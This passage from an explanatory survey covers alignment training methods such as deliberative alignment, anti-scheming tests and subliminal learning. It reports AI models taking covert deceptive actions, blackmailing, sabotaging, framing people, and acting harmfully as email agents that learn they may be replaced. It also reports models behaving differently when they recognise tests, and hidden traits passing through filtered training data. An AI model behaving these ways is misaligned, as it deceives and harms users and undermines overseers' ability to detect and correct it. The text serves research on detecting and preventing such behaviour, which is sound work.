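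2. A program puts the safety rules for one category of request into the model's prompt. The model reasons about a request in that category, citing the rules, and then replies.
3. A judge model that can also see the rules scores the results, and the program keeps the good ones.
4. The program removes the rules from the prompt, as STaR removes its hint, and the developers fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the reply.
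5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning and finds a question about taking payments that the police can't trace. It then recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

OpenAI used the method on o1, its first reasoning model. Compared with GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful replies and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the other models didn't reason at length before answering. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) describes a similar loop in which a model reasons from written guidelines, a filter selects among its responses, and the model trains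 on the selected responses with the guidelines removed from the prompt.

### Tests in unfamiliar situations

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether deliberative alignment could prevent scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They measured how often models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training on a short set of rules against deception reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for the reasoning model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The 26 evaluations came from different researchers than the training material did, and covered different situations.

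On conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. One possible reason is that the models recognised the other evaluations as tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) found that the share of responses in which o3 wrote about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after training, and o4-mini's from 0.9% to 5.5%. Editing o3's reasoning to remove such thoughts increased covert actions. The rise would explain at most 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point drop in covert actions and 4.6 of o4-mini's 8.4, even if every additional such response would otherwise have been covert. The models may also have recognised some tests without writing about it.

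Anthropic found that good behaviour in the demonstrations was not enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of model-written demonstrations:

| Training data | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
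| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, keeping only responses that avoid the harmful act | 15% |
| The same, written with a prompt about values that training then removes | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The responses written with the values prompt explained why the harmful act was wrong, while the others often just ignored the opportunity to commit it. The advice set was especially efficient. It had 3 million tokens, about a tenth as many as the scenario sets, and it didn't resemble the tests, because the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. In the last step of making the set, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's principles and rewrote the reply, much as in Constitutional AI. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data, so here too the trained model behaved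 better than the model that wrote its training data did by default.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared demonstrations with documents that explain the rules. They trained two open models on simple conversations and tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Training on demonstrations that included reasoning, a method based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 48% of tests for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% for Qwen3-32B. When training began with documents discussing the rules and the reasons for them, the rates fell to 5% and 7%. With enough demonstrations (up to 80,000), Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without the documents. The comparison left out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning stage.

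A smaller experiment shows why demonstrations alone may not be enough. Two copies of a Llama model were trained on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American culture. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The cheese conversations fit either explanation, so they couldn't show which one was intended.

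Training can also make safe replies more likely without removing the old unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small students on safety reasoning from seven teachers. When a student gave an unsafe reply, it often gave safe replies to the same request in more than half of eight attempts. The trained student's internal state most resembled that of the model before training when it gave unsafe replies. Choosing the reply with the least resemblance reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores fell by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

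*ThinkSafe* (2026) found that safety demonstrations from another model family sometimes made a student safer but consistently weakened its reasoning, while demonstrations the student wrote itself preserved its reasoning. This fits the evidence that models learn more easily from text in their own style.

### Whose reading of the rules sets the limit

People write the principles, but models interpret them in each case, first to write the demonstration and then usually to judge it. The trained model's conduct is therefore limited by those interpretations, which may differ from what the people meant. As with self-judged answers, the filter doesn't catch a misinterpretation shared by the models that write and judge the demonstration.

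Apollo Research found that in rare cases the trained models invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, after training on bare rules, reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting demonstrations with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This worked worse than checking only whether the model had avoided the harmful act, because the preference model's scores were a poor measure of conduct in these scenarios.

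The rules can also fail to settle a case. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that over 300,000 test queries that forced models to choose between values had revealed thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in developers' written rules. In these cases, what the demonstration teaches depends on the model's own priorities. Models now have some part in the rules as well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that guides Claude's training, lists several Claude models among its contributors.

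### Subliminal learning

Deliberative alignment gives a model an instruction, collects its responses, and trains on them with the instruction removed. The same procedure can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the responses. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
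2. A program discards any response that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student often names owls much more than before. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and reasoning traces. In the most worrying version, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning that looked aligned, and training on it could make the student misaligned.

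In control experiments, students trained on lists from a teacher without the preference didn't acquire it, so training on numbers alone doesn't cause the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the responses, changing only their order, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. They also found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

A theorem in their paper explains why a shared start helps. Suppose a small change d to the base model's parameters gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student starts from the same base model and learns to match those outputs, its first small training step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

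d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The second controls its preference for owls, and the numbers the model writes depend on the sum of the two. Raising the second parameter by 2 gives the teacher its preference and raises the sum by 2. A student that learns to match the teacher's numbers raises each parameter by 1, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference. In a different base model, the numbers might depend on parameters unrelated to owls.

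The theorem covers one small step and allows the overlap to be zero, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training.

### How strong and how general the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions it can change the model in. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

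In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the first result to training settings. Once they tuned the training step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to show the effect. Transfer also became stronger with penalties that keep a model close to its starting point, although one might expect them to protect it.

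Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. They then tested how much the teacher and student must share. They compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students trained on lists from an unbiased model:

| What the two Pythia models shared | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
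|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but with number lists the effect is usually much weaker without one. On-policy distillation depended less on a shared base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In that method, the teacher's probabilities can favour words such as "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In a related version, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer.

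The effect has other limits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. A more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer. Nief and colleagues found that the preference usually appeared only when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with matching instructions and 13.0% with no opening instructions, compared with 8.9% before training.

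### What screening the data can miss

Models can also pick up a preference from longer text that has been filtered. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a biased teacher's paraphrases, after strict checks that the meaning was unchanged. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

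In phantom transfer, a method that Feng and colleagues also tested, the teacher answers ordinary requests and a judge that knows the hidden preference removes suspicious answers. The student still picks up the preference, sometimes even when it is a different model from the teacher. Follow-up studies found that the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference that people and models could often detect, so the transfer was partly due to imperfect filtering.

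The teacher doesn't even have to write the data. In logit-linear selection, it only chooses from existing pairs of responses to a prompt p, where people or a model had preferred response r⁺ to r⁻. Each pair gets a score:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the teacher's probability for a response and s is an instruction such as "You love owls". If the instruction raises the odds of the preferred response over the other from 2 to 3, w is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference stated in the instruction. A model used as a checker could therefore pass on a bias through the examples it keeps.

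The problem extends beyond harmless preferences. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

When developers distil a model that follows instructions and check only its answers, they don't test its other dispositions, such as whether it would deceive a user. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces used to train smaller models passed checks on answers and readability, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for the students themselves.

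Using a teacher from another family may reduce hidden transfer, but it gives up the familiar style that helps a student learn. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for undesirable traits. Developers would also need to test the student broadly. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday replies. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different but related trait, which a test for the original would miss.
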